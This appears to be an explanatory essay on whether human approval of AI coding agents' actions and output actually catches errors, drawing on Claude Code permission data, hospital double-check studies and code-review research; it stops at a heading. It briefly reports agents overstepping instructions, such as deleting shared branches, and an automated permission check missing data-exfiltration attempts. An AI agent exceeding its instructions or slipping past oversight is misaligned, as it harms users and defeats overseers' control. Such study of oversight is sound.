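# Does human review of AI agent work catch errors or merely certify them?

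## What it means for a review to catch an error

Human review of AI agents is a safeguard in which a person approves or rejects what an AI system wants to do, or has already done, before the result takes effect. For example, a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same project). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names fit a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. The command appears on the screen, and the developer clicks approve. Perhaps the developer meant only the branches on their own machine. The example comes from the incident log behind Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the AI company describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, handles permissions.

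A human approval for the deletion is now on file. Whether anyone reviewed the deletion depends on what the developer would have done with a different command, which the file does not show. A developer who would have approved any command has certified the deletion without checking it. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), similarly distinguishes effective human oversight of automated decisions in general from a symbolic gesture. It counts oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

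### Actions and finished work

An AI agent plans and acts on its own to reach a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its surroundings. This definition roughly follows the one for software agents in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a study based on interviews with 17 developers who use them. A program that only completes a line of code as someone types is not an agent. Below, the producer is the person or agent whose work is under review, and the checker is the person or program that approves or rejects it.

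People approve two different things. One is a single action, such as the deletion above. The request for approval is called a permission prompt, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's plans have by default used a program that allows or blocks each action in the person's place. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

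People also approve finished work. The agent writes the code, and a person then reads it, tests it and accepts it or sends it back. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, who talked about this kind of review more than any other and rarely watched an agent while it worked. Finished work can contain a silent defect, a fault that the available tests do not reveal.

In both settings, a checker counts here as catching an error only if it rejects or corrects the faulty item. Noticing the fault is not enough, because a checker can notice it and still accept the item. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026), one AI reviewer accepted 28 wrong patches (proposed changes to code), even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

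### Why accuracy and approval rates mislead

Suppose a checker receives 1,000 items and 20 are faulty. The base rate, which is the share of arriving items that are faulty, is 2%. The figures below are invented and describe three checkers who each see the same 1,000 items.

| Checker | Faulty, rejected | Faulty, approved | Sound, rejected | Sound, approved | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
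| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 100% | 98.0% |
| Weak | 2 | 18 | 28 | 952 | 97% | 95.4% |
| Strong | 15 | 5 | 15 | 965 | 97% | 98.0% |

The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the checker rejects or corrects. It is 75% for the strong checker, 10% for the weak one and zero for the one who approves everything. An escape is a faulty item that the checker approves. The strong checker has 5 escapes and the weak one has 18. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the checker rejects. It is 1.5% for the strong checker (15 of 980) and 2.9% for the weak one. The approval rate is the share of all items that the checker approves.

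When faults are rare, accuracy (the share of decisions that were right) is a misleading way to compare the three checkers, because it mostly counts sound items that would have gone through without review. The checker who approves everything is right 980 times out of 1,000 without reading anything. The strong checker is also right 980 times, after stopping three quarters of the faults but turning away 15 sound items. The weak checker comes last, despite stopping two faults.

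Weather forecasters faced this problem in 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes, and claimed an accuracy of between 95.6% and 98.6%. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* notes that Finley would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornadoes". His forecasts still carried information. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, rates them 36% better than random chance on a measure that corrects for lucky guesses.

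The approval rate is no better as a guide. It mixes three quantities:

approval rate = (1 − base rate) × (1 − false rejection rate) + base rate × (1 − catch rate)

Anyone who knows only the approval rate has one equation with three unknowns. The weak and the strong checker both approve 97% of items. A perfect checker would also approve 97% if the producer got 30 items in 1,000 wrong, and so would a checker who rejected 3% at random.

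Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company takes this to suggest that many users click by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Either explanation alone could account for the figure. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, so users are willing to refuse an agent something. But neither rejection rate measures how often users catch errors, because a user may reject a workable plan out of preference, and nobody has counted how many of the plans or commands were faulty.

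### What an approval is worth

What separates catching from certifying is how much the checker's approval depends on the item. The likelihood ratio of an approval expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio of an approval = P(approve | sound) / P(approve | faulty)

The ratio is the probability that the checker approves a sound item divided by the probability that the checker approves a faulty one. The strong checker approves 965 of 980 sound items (0.985) and 5 of 20 faulty ones (0.25), so the ratio is 3.9. For the weak checker, the probabilities are 0.971 and 0.90, and the ratio is 1.08. The checker who approves everything has a ratio of exactly 1. At a ratio of 1, an approval carries no information about the item, and the review only certifies. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the review catches.

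The ratio also shows how much an approval should raise confidence that an item is sound. Before review, the odds that an item is sound are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds after approval of 193 to 1 for the strong checker, about 53 to 1 for the weak one, and still 49 to 1 for the one who approves everything. The work this last checker approves is 98% sound, but only because the producer made it that way.

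Medicine has long used the same measure for diagnostic tests. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines the likelihood ratio of a test result as its probability in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. If a fault is the disease, an approval is a negative result, and its likelihood ratio is the inverse of the ratio above. The paper reports that a likelihood ratio below 0.1 is, in most circumstances, strong evidence for ruling a disease out, which corresponds to a ratio above 10 for an approval in the measure used here. Even the strong checker in the table falls well short of 10. The numerator, the probability of approving sound work, cannot exceed 1, so a checker who misses a quarter of the faults cannot have a ratio above 4, and a ratio above 10 requires catching more than nine faults in ten.

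The likelihood ratio allows a comparison between checkers who work with very different producers, because its formula does not include the base rate. But the same checker's ratio can change. *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease* points out that the likelihood ratios of medical tests vary with the setting, earlier tests, and the patient's age and sex. The ratio for a person reading commands probably varies at least as much, including with the time of day.

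A reviewer whose approvals have a high ratio can still reject a lot of sound work. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted defects in scientific software and passed the altered code to AI reviewers. The reviewer Zhou chose for the system rejected 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, and its approvals had a ratio of about 20, but it also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect.

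Such results depend on two separate properties of a checker. Sensitivity is how well the checker can tell faulty items from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence it requires before rejecting an item. A checker can raise its catch rate without becoming more sensitive by rejecting on less evidence, but it will then also reject more sound items. Greater sensitivity raises the catch rate without adding false rejections. Among the eight AI models that Zhou compared as reviewers, defects caught ranged from 31 to 46 out of 47, and false rejections from 0 to 40 out of 69. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes, as one would expect if they differed from the others at least partly in criterion.

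The terms "sensitivity" and "criterion" come from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. In some conditions, participants also saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the conditions, but the criterion did. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare the theme present than people working without AI. Task knowledge improved sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion. Judging word sets is quite different from approving a deletion, but a study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the change in how much evidence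 people required.

### Where catch rates come from

Software can log approvals, but calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many items were faulty, including the ones reviewers missed. Reviewers are a poor source for that number. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Researchers have three other ways to get the number of faulty items.

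Researchers can measure whether checkers find errors by planting known faults, called seeded errors. The advantage is that they know how many faults there are. Dissanayake and colleagues could report that participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects because the researchers had planted the defects themselves. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command; 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The weakness is that both the fault and its setting are artificial. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. They were also working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful.

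The measured catch rate also depends on which faults are tested. When Anthropic tested an early version of its automated permission check, the program missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap is not due only to the first set being synthetic. Still, anyone who had seen only the synthetic result would have overestimated how well the check handled the real cases.

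A test with many planted errors will also usually overstate how well a checker performs when errors are rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of faults when there are few to find. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that laboratory search tasks typically put a target in half of the trials, whereas the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%.

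Seeding can also distort the false rejection rate, because items the researcher labels sound may contain defects. Zhou found that most objections to the supposedly defect-free changes named real weaknesses. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, 18 of 27 rejections of patches counted as correct pointed to a real defect that the official fix shared.

Researchers can instead take ordinary work and check it again by a better method. In hospitals, for example, an observer follows a nurse on the medication round, writes down every dose given and afterwards compares the notes with the prescriptions. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* describes this procedure as the standard for detecting errors. The faults are real and occur at their natural rate, but the better method also misses some, and any fault that both checks miss is left out of the calculation. Suppose that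 a re-check of the weak checker's approvals finds 12 of the 18 escapes. The measured catch rate is then 2 in 14, or 14%, although the true rate is 10%. Selecting which work to re-check can distort the result even more. When Anthropic used a model to re-grade real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it took only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so the count left out any harm those systems had overlooked.

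The easiest source to use is errors that came to light later, in incident reports, complaints or corrections. It is also the most misleading, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed and chose to report. The National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) lists time pressure, fear of punishment and seeing no benefit among the reasons hospital staff do not report. According to *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, direct surveillance and computerised methods detect up to eight times as much as voluntary reporting. Anthropic's 52 real cases have some of the same weakness, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, which excludes any dangerous action that a user approved and nobody ever noticed.

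Missing reports nearly always make the checker look better. If only 2 of the weak checker's 18 escapes are ever reported, the files will contain 4 faults, 2 of them caught, and a catch rate of 10% will look like 50%.

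## Catch rates measured where professionals check each other's work

When one professional checks another's work, measured catch rates range from zero to 100%. The measurements below come from health care, where a pharmacist or a second nurse often checks a medicine before the patient gets it, and from software, where a colleague reads a change before it goes into the shared code. In both fields, checkers tend to do well when they can compare the work with something specific, such as a prescription, and badly when they have to work out the right answer themselves. But there are enough exceptions to show that a reference alone does not make a check effective.

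Readers usually see several of the best-known figures in summaries rather than in the original studies. *Independent Double Checks*, a bulletin from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), tabulates results by Campbell (1998), Grasha (2001), Jensen (2004), White (2010) and Douglass (2018), each with colleagues. The rows for Campbell, Grasha, Jensen and Douglass in the table below follow ISMP's descriptions. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, summarises a 2006 study of a hospital pharmacy by Cina and colleagues.

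The last two rows come from simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) hid errors in a mock hospital room and asked pairs of ward staff to give a patient morphine. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* covers mistakes that staff made themselves while treating a simulated emergency in a child.

| Study | Who checked what | Origin of the errors | Errors | Catch rate |
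|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell (1998) | Pharmacy staff: dispensed medicines | Ordinary work | – | 95% |
| Grasha (2001) | Pharmacists: medication carts and sample orders | Planted | – | 95% |
| Cina (2006) | Hospital pharmacists: doses filled by technicians | Ordinary work | 5,075 | 79% |
| Jensen (2004) | Second person: drugs given during anaesthesia | Review of known errors | – | 58% |
| White (2010) | Nurses: infusion pump settings | Simulation | 60 per checklist | 80–90% |
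| White (2010) | Nurses: patient's identity, no checklist item for it | Simulation | 20 | 15% |
| White (2010) | Nurses: patient's identity, with a checklist item | Simulation | 20 | 80% |
| White (2010) | Nurses: drug label against the order | Simulation | 20 per checklist | 45% and 60% |
| White (2010) | Nurses: whether the order made clinical sense | Simulation | 30 per checklist | 0% |
| Douglass (2018) | Nurses: wrong vial | Simulation | – | 54% alone, 100% with a double check |
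| Douglass (2018) | Nurses: wrong dose for the patient's weight | Simulation | – | 9% alone, 33% with a double check |
| Hannou and colleagues | Pairs of ward staff: patient, drug, expiry date, allergy | Simulation | 344 | 58% |
| *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* | Nurses: drugs ordered and prepared in an emergency | Simulation | 29 | 0% |

A dash means ISMP doesn't give the number of errors. Nine of the 13 rows come from simulations, and Grasha's errors were also artificial, so only Campbell, Cina and Jensen describe mistakes from ordinary work.

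Without false rejection rates, these figures give only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio of an approval, 1 / (1 − catch rate). The limit is 20 at a catch rate of 95%, slightly under 5 at 79%, and 2.4 at 58%. For the nurses who caught 15% of the wrong-patient errors, it is less than 1.2, so their approval was almost no evidence that the drug was going to the right person.

### How solid the 95% is

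ISMP cites studies in which double checks detected "up to 95% of errors", and calculates that such a check would cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%. Two results in its table support the 95% figure.

The first is Campbell's, in which an independent double check caught 95% of dispensing errors and the error rate fell from 5% to 0.25%. This fall adds no further support, because it follows from the catch rate. If 5% of items are faulty and the checker misses one fault in twenty, 0.25% of items remain faulty.

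Grasha's result is harder to interpret because two sources describe it differently. According to ISMP, the researchers put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and an independent double check caught 95% of them. But Pharmacy Times (2002), in an overview of Grasha's research, gives the 95% under the heading of self-monitoring and "deferred verification", which suggests that pharmacists rechecked their own work after a delay. If so, the number measures how well people find their own mistakes on a second look rather than how well a second person finds them. A second person might do better still, since ISMP holds that practitioners are better at finding other people's errors than their own.

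There is also a conflict between this 95% and another result that ISMP attributes to the same 2001 publication. Community pharmacists took completed prescriptions that were waiting for pickup and checked them at random. As Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) reports, 4.2% of the 5,700 prescriptions contained errors. Suppose that a pharmacist had already checked each of these prescriptions once and had corrected every error found. The share still faulty would be:

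share faulty after the check = base rate × (1 − catch rate)

With a catch rate of 95%, the base rate of errors would have to be 0.042 / 0.05, or 84%, and no pharmacy gets that many prescriptions wrong. Even a catch rate of 79% would imply a base rate of 20%. So either the everyday check in these pharmacies caught far less than 95% of errors, or the random re-check counted minor faults that the everyday check was never meant to find, or both. Either way, the 95% catch rate for planted errors doesn't measure what pharmacists catch on an ordinary day.

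The best pharmacy figure probably comes from Cina's study. Observers examined 140,755 doses that technicians had filled over seven months at an academic hospital, and found errors in 3.6% of them. Pharmacists then made their routine check. According to AHRQ, they caught 4,016 errors and missed 1,059, a catch rate of 79%. The missed errors amounted to about five faulty doses a day. The errors were real and occurred at their natural rate, and the observers could count the missed ones because they had checked the doses themselves. But the result comes from a single hospital, and the count excludes any error that both the observers and the pharmacists missed.

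Another pharmacy study, *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication*, reports accuracy instead of a catch rate. It describes a programme that trained 41 pharmacy technicians to check medication cassettes, and the certified technicians exceeded 99.8% accuracy. That figure may well reflect excellent checking, but it could also reflect how few errors there were to catch. If only one dose in 500 had been faulty, someone who approved every cassette without checking it would also have reached 99.8%.

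Jensen's 58% for anaesthesia has a different weakness because it comes from a review of drug errors that somebody had already detected. The calculation therefore excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the ones a second person is most likely to have missed. ISMP reports that the second-person check was the most effective single measure in the study, and that comparison may hold even if the 58% is too high.

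### Comparing with a written reference

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check*, would reserve the word "check" for comparing information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A pharmacy checker does this when comparing a prescription with the medicine. The paper contrasts a check with a "plausibility review", in which a professional uses their own knowledge to judge whether something is right. For example, a nurse might read a prescription and realise that the drug needs a different carrier solution.

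Hospitals and researchers call both tasks double checking. Pfeiffer and colleagues discuss a review of 13 studies of double checking, very few of which specified what the checker was supposed to do. A single catch rate for "double checking" therefore averages over quite different kinds of work.

White's simulation is useful because the same nurses did both kinds of check. Ten nurses from a chemotherapy unit each checked 14 infusion pumps that a colleague, played by an actor, had programmed. They also had their own patients to look after, and other actors interrupted them. The nurses used one checklist for half of the pumps and a second checklist for the other half. The researchers had planted four types of error.

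Both checklists took nurses through the pump settings one by one, and nurses caught 80 to 90% of the errors in those settings. For the patient's identity, the old checklist had an instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's armband but no separate item for it, and nurses caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors. The new checklist had an item for checking the name and record number on the armband against the label, and nurses caught 16 of 20.

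The new item made the nurses walk to the bedside and look at the patient's armband. The armband was on the patient's wrist in both conditions, so the improvement from 15% to 80% cannot be due to the nurses gaining a reference.

The third type of error was a mismatch between the drug label and the doctor's order, two documents that should agree. Nurses caught 9 of 20 such errors with the old form and 12 of 20 with the new one, a difference that could easily be chance with so few errors. Both forms included an instruction to check the label against the order, but neither specified which entries to compare. Both catch rates are well below the rate for pump settings, which counts against the idea that people catch most errors whenever they have something to compare with.

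Hannou's simulation points the same way, with more participants. At Lausanne University Hospital, 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared an opioid for a mannequin. The hospital requires an independent double check for opioids. The researchers took the four planted errors from incidents in the same department, and staff could have found each one from written information in the room:

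- The name and date of birth on the wristband differed slightly from the medical record, and 60% of pairs noticed.
- The cabinet did not contain the prescribed strength and form of morphine, and 55% noticed.
- The open bottle was past its expiry date, and 63% noticed.
- The patient's record listed an opioid allergy, and 55% noticed.

These participants knew they were in a training session on safe drug administration, with two assessors watching, which if anything should have raised the rates. The study also reports that the median pair got 6 of 8 items right, but four of the eight don't belong in a catch rate because they tested whether staff avoided making errors themselves, such as drawing up the wrong volume.

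The assessors' notes on the double check help explain the misses. The assessors looked for seven elements, including whether the pair verified each of the five basic points (patient, drug, dose, route and time). The median pair completed one of the seven. Just under half verified the dose, and only 24% verified the patient's identity at this stage. Some pairs had noticed the wrong wristband earlier, but most pairs made no comparison during the formal double check that could have revealed it.

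Professional habit seems to have mattered as well. Of 24 physician pairs, 18 found the allergy, compared with 29 of 62 pairs of nurses and assistants. But 46% of physician pairs noticed the expired bottle, compared with 69% of the others. The researchers compared the groups on many items, so one or two such differences could arise by chance, but these differences fit the idea that people look where their job usually requires them to.

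A checker can fail in two ways here, and a catch rate combines them:

catch rate = P(makes the relevant comparison) × P(notices the mismatch, given the comparison)

White's new checklist item probably affected mainly the first probability. The resuscitation study shows that the second can also be very low. Its observers recorded 29 ordering and preparation errors that could still have been corrected when the nurses did their double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the faulty step and did not identify the error. In the other 15, the check apparently did not include the faulty step.

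The nurses' checks caught none of the 29 errors, so a record that two nurses checked a dose does not guarantee that the dose was right, even when they did check it. If the errors were independent, the true catch rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. An emergency with a child is also a harder setting than a pharmacy counter.

### Reasoning the work through again

White's fourth type of error was an order that made no clinical sense for the patient. The label, the order and the pump could all match, so the nurse could find the problem only by comparing the dose with their own knowledge of chemotherapy. The new checklist included a stop sign and a question about whether the order made sense, given everything the nurse knew. No nurse caught any of these errors with either checklist.

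White and colleagues suggested that people going mechanically through a list may find it hard to switch to critical thinking. Pfeiffer and colleagues adopt this explanation and recommend doing the plausibility review at a separate time and place, without interruptions. The proposal is reasonable, but the result could have other causes. The nurses may have lacked the knowledge to recognise these errors, or assumed that the doctor and the pharmacist had already judged the order. Testing the same nurses on the same orders, without pumps or checklists, would help to separate these possibilities.

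The Douglass rows show a similar gap. Nurses working alone caught 54% of wrong vials but 9% of wrong doses. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that nurses could identify the wrong vial by comparing information but needed their own knowledge to identify the wrong dose.

In software, nearly all review is of the second kind. The reviewer usually has a description of what a code change should do, but no correct version to compare it with. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) is the largest source here on which faults reviewers find and miss. It covers Chromium OS, an open-source operating system whose developers must have every change reviewed.

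Paul and colleagues built two collections of code reviews. For the first, they searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words, such as "overflow" and "race". They read the promising ones and found 516 reviews in which a reviewer had identified a security defect and the code's author had agreed. For the second, they traced 239 security defects that people had reported later to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 reviews in which reviewers had approved those changes.

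The study's 516 catches out of 890 reviews do not give a catch rate of 58%, because the researchers chose reviews by their outcome. This design, called a case-control study, is common in medicine, where researchers might compare 500 people who have a disease with 400 who do not. The proportion of sick people in such a study doesn't measure how common the disease is. Similarly, the 58% depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for catches and for escapes. If only one escape in ten has ever come to light, there were 3,740 escapes and the catch rate is about 12%. If instead the tracker contained every escape but the word search found only half of the catches, the catch rate is 73%.

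The design is much better suited to comparing one type of defect with another. The following table gives eight of the 15 types.

| Type of defect | Reviews that found it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Improper synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
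| Improper access control | 8 | 58 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

The ratio of found to missed defects is 71 to 4, or about 18, for resources that the code failed to release. It is 9 to 72, or 0.125, for input validation, which means checking that outside data is safe to use. The first ratio is 142 times the second. That factor would be the same at any overall catch rate if both searches were equally thorough for every type of defect.

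The searches were probably not equally thorough. The search words included "leak", "race" and the names of several dangerous functions, so reviewers' comments about these problems were easy to find. A comment that some input "could be anything" might have contained none of the search words. The count of misses is also biased, because it includes only defects that somebody reported as a security problem. If a reviewer overlooks a dangerous function and it never causes trouble, nobody opens a report. This may partly explain the score of 53 to 0. Still, these biases would have to be enormous to account for a factor of 142, so the general pattern is probably real.

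Part of the pattern fits the contrast between comparing and reasoning. Some functions in the C programming language copy text without checking whether there is room for it. Programmers know these functions by name, so a reviewer can match them against a remembered list, much as a pharmacist matches a label. When the fault is missing input validation, the reviewer has no line of code to match and has to imagine what an attacker might send.

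Race conditions are an exception to the pattern that catch rates fall when a fault has to be inferred. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. To find one, the reviewer has to think through possible orders of events, with no reference to consult. Reviewers still found them in 73 of the 83 reviews in the collection.

Paul and colleagues argue instead that reviewers tend to find defects visible in a few lines of code and miss those that require running the program or understanding a larger part of it. The distance between the relevant pieces of information would then matter more than whether the task is comparing or inferring. This would also explain why two seemingly similar types of defect have such different ratios. Failure to release a resource has a ratio of 71 to 4, and a reviewer can often see that an opening step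 has no closing step nearby. Use of a resource after its release has a ratio of 3 to 62, and the release and the later use may be far apart.

The same explanation could apply to some of the hospital results. In Lausanne, the allergy was listed in the electronic record, while the morphine was in the cabinet. In the chemotherapy simulation, the armband was at the bedside, away from the pump and the paperwork. Direct comparison could reveal all of these errors, but someone first had to bring together the things to be compared.

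### Telling the checker what to look for

If checkers often miss errors because they never make the right comparison, directing them to it should help, as it did for White's nurses. For code, *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) cites a more mixed result from Braz and colleagues. Explicitly asking reviewers to focus on security greatly increased their probability of finding a security defect, but also giving them a security checklist did not increase it further.

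The second finding may only appear to contradict White's because the two checklists gave different kinds of guidance. An item such as "check the name on the armband against the label" specifies where to look and what counts as an error. A checklist for code can include input validation, but the reviewer must still work out which inputs matter and what could go wrong with them. White's stop sign was of this second kind, and it did not help either.

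The Chromium OS data contain another sign that directing reviewers' attention matters. Reviewers were more likely to find a security defect in a change that its author had labelled a bug fix. Paul and colleagues had expected this because a bug fix may draw more attention. Their statistical model controlled for several other features of the review, but bug fixes may differ from other changes in ways it did not account for.

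General instructions to be careful do much less. In Lausanne, the five points and the double check were already standard practice in the department, and 22% of participants rated their knowledge of them as high before the session. Yet the pairs carried out very little of the procedure. Another reminder that double checks are important would not have included the specific instruction to pick up the bottle and read the date.

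Reviewers can also find a defect without getting it fixed. Yu and colleagues examined 20,995 review comments from four large open-source projects and identified 614 that pointed out a security defect. Developers usually followed the reviewer's suggestion. When they left the defect in place, it was mainly because they disagreed with the reviewer or did not think the defect worth fixing at that point. A catch rate can't be calculated from the 614 comments because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers missed.

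### Which checks remain for people

The evidence supports a narrower explanation than the initial one. Catch rates of 80% and above mostly occur where a procedure directs the checker to compare two specific pieces of information, and any mismatch is the error. Without that direction, the rate can fall to 15%, even when the reference is in plain sight. When nurses must rely on their own knowledge to recognize an error, their catch rates range from zero to about a third. Race conditions remain an exception to this pattern, though the method behind the Chromium OS figures makes it hard to tell how large.

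Comparisons of this specific kind are also the easiest to automate. ISMP already recommends barcode scanning over a manual double check for confirming the right drug, dose and patient. It would keep manual checks for a small number of high-risk tasks, such as programming infusion pumps. As machines take over the comparisons, human checkers are increasingly left to judge whether an order is sensible, the task on which their record is weakest. Software has gone a long way in this direction, because automated tests compare a program's output with the expected result and leave reviewers to find whatever the tests do not reveal. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues were doing this kind of work when they resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) in programs they had built with a coding agent. That rate is well below the rates for pharmacists, though above those for nurses judging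 a dose.

A checker can sometimes turn a reasoning task into a comparison by working out the answer independently. Pfeiffer and colleagues use the example of counting pills. The second person counts without knowing the first person's result and writes the number down before comparing the two. An error shows up as a mismatch unless both people made it. However, the second person has to repeat the work. This takes a minute or two for a pill count or a dose calculation, but it could take a person days for a program that an agent wrote in an afternoon, and people use agents to avoid that labour.

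A permission prompt has a related problem. The developer who approved deleting the shared branches could compare the command with the request to "clean up old branches", and the two matched. But the request did not specify whether the branches were on the server or on the developer's own machine. The developer could check that only against their own intention, and the prompt could help only if they had already thought of the question.

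## How volume and reading time affect the catch rate

A checker who receives more items has less time for each one, works longer without a break and sees similar requests more often. Each of these can cause missed errors, and people tend to call the result fatigue whichever is responsible. Too little time per item can cause a miss as easily on the first item of the day as on the last. Attention can decline over a long session even when the checker has plenty of time. A break might restore attention, but it doesn't give the checker more time per item. Checkers can also habituate, which means they respond less to something the more often they see it. This can develop over weeks, even in someone who sees only a few requests a day.

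### Less time for each item

The arithmetic of reading time is simple:

time per item = minutes available / number of items

Suppose a developer can spend 60 minutes a day on permission prompts, and comparing a command properly with the original request takes 30 seconds. With 120 prompts, there is just enough time. With 300, each prompt gets 12 seconds. If the developer reads 120 of the 300 properly and approves the rest unread, a catch rate of 75% on the commands they read becomes 30% overall:

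overall catch rate = catch rate with proper reading × minutes available / minutes needed = 0.75 × 60 / 150

Missed errors then grow faster than volume. If 2% of commands are faulty, 120 prompts contain 2.4 faulty commands on average, and reviewers miss 0.6 of them. The 300 prompts contain 6, and reviewers miss 4.2, which is seven times as many misses from 2.5 times as many prompts.

A developer who gave every prompt 12 seconds might do better or worse than this, depending on how much a person can find in that time. In 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists each report 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 scans of similar complexity at twice that speed. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 reports at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse when they read faster.

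These are misses per scan, so the catch rate depends on how many major findings the scans contained. If every scan had one, the catch rate fell from 90% to 73%. If only half did, it fell from 80% to 47%. The experiment was small, and Muroff and Berlin, cited in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, complain that many articles on this topic use only a few radiologists reading a limited number of images. Sokolovskaya says in the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015) that a larger study at several hospitals, with a more typical mix of cases, would help confirm the result.

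A smaller cut in time had a smaller effect in a simulated pharmacy. Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002), in *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, trained 102 college-aged people to look for errors in prescriptions. Over two hours, some checked 72 orders (100 seconds each) and others checked 120 (60 seconds each). Detection accuracy was modestly lower with 120 orders, but that group did not report a significantly heavier workload or a worse mood. Checkers' sense of being overloaded may therefore be a poor warning that their accuracy is falling.

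For code, the usual measure is lines read per hour. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs. Review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after the analysis accounted for each developer's ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs. At that rate, a person would need ten hours to review 2,000 lines from an agent, and perhaps longer, because the developers in this study were reviewing their own programs. Those developers followed the Personal Software Process, which *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) recommends for developers checking their own work.

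Inspection records from NASA are less consistent. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, compared inspections that kept to the agency's recommended pages per hour with those that did not. Before 1995, inspections that complied found an average of 15.6 defects, against 7.4 for the others. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1. That difference could easily be chance, and only 23 of the later inspections had complied.

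In the combined NASA data, inspections at the recommended pace found more defects per page than faster ones, but fewer per hour of work. This would make sense if reviewers find the easy defects in their first minutes on a page and fewer after that. A team with a fixed number of hours may therefore find the most defects by reading fast, although it will miss more on each page.

Reading times in ordinary work are harder to interpret because checkers choose their own pace. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study comparing how long radiologists spent on control scans and on scans whose reports later turned out to contain a discrepancy. The 27 CT exams with discrepancies took 25.8 minutes on average and the controls 25.0. For 30 X-ray exams, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was significant. But radiologists probably slow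 down for difficult scans, on which they are also more likely to make errors, and this could hide any harm from reading too fast.

In the hospital study *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision* (2026), pharmacists corrected the lists of medicines that students had compiled for newly admitted patients. Pharmacists who took longer corrected more errors, with a correlation of 0.45 across 317 lists, but this may partly be because correcting an error takes time. When another student had supervised the work, pharmacists spent 11 minutes per list instead of 23 and corrected 0.9 errors per list instead of 1.5. Supervision may well have improved the lists, but the count would also have fallen if pharmacists had missed more errors in the shorter time, because it includes only the errors they corrected.

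### Workload in pharmacies

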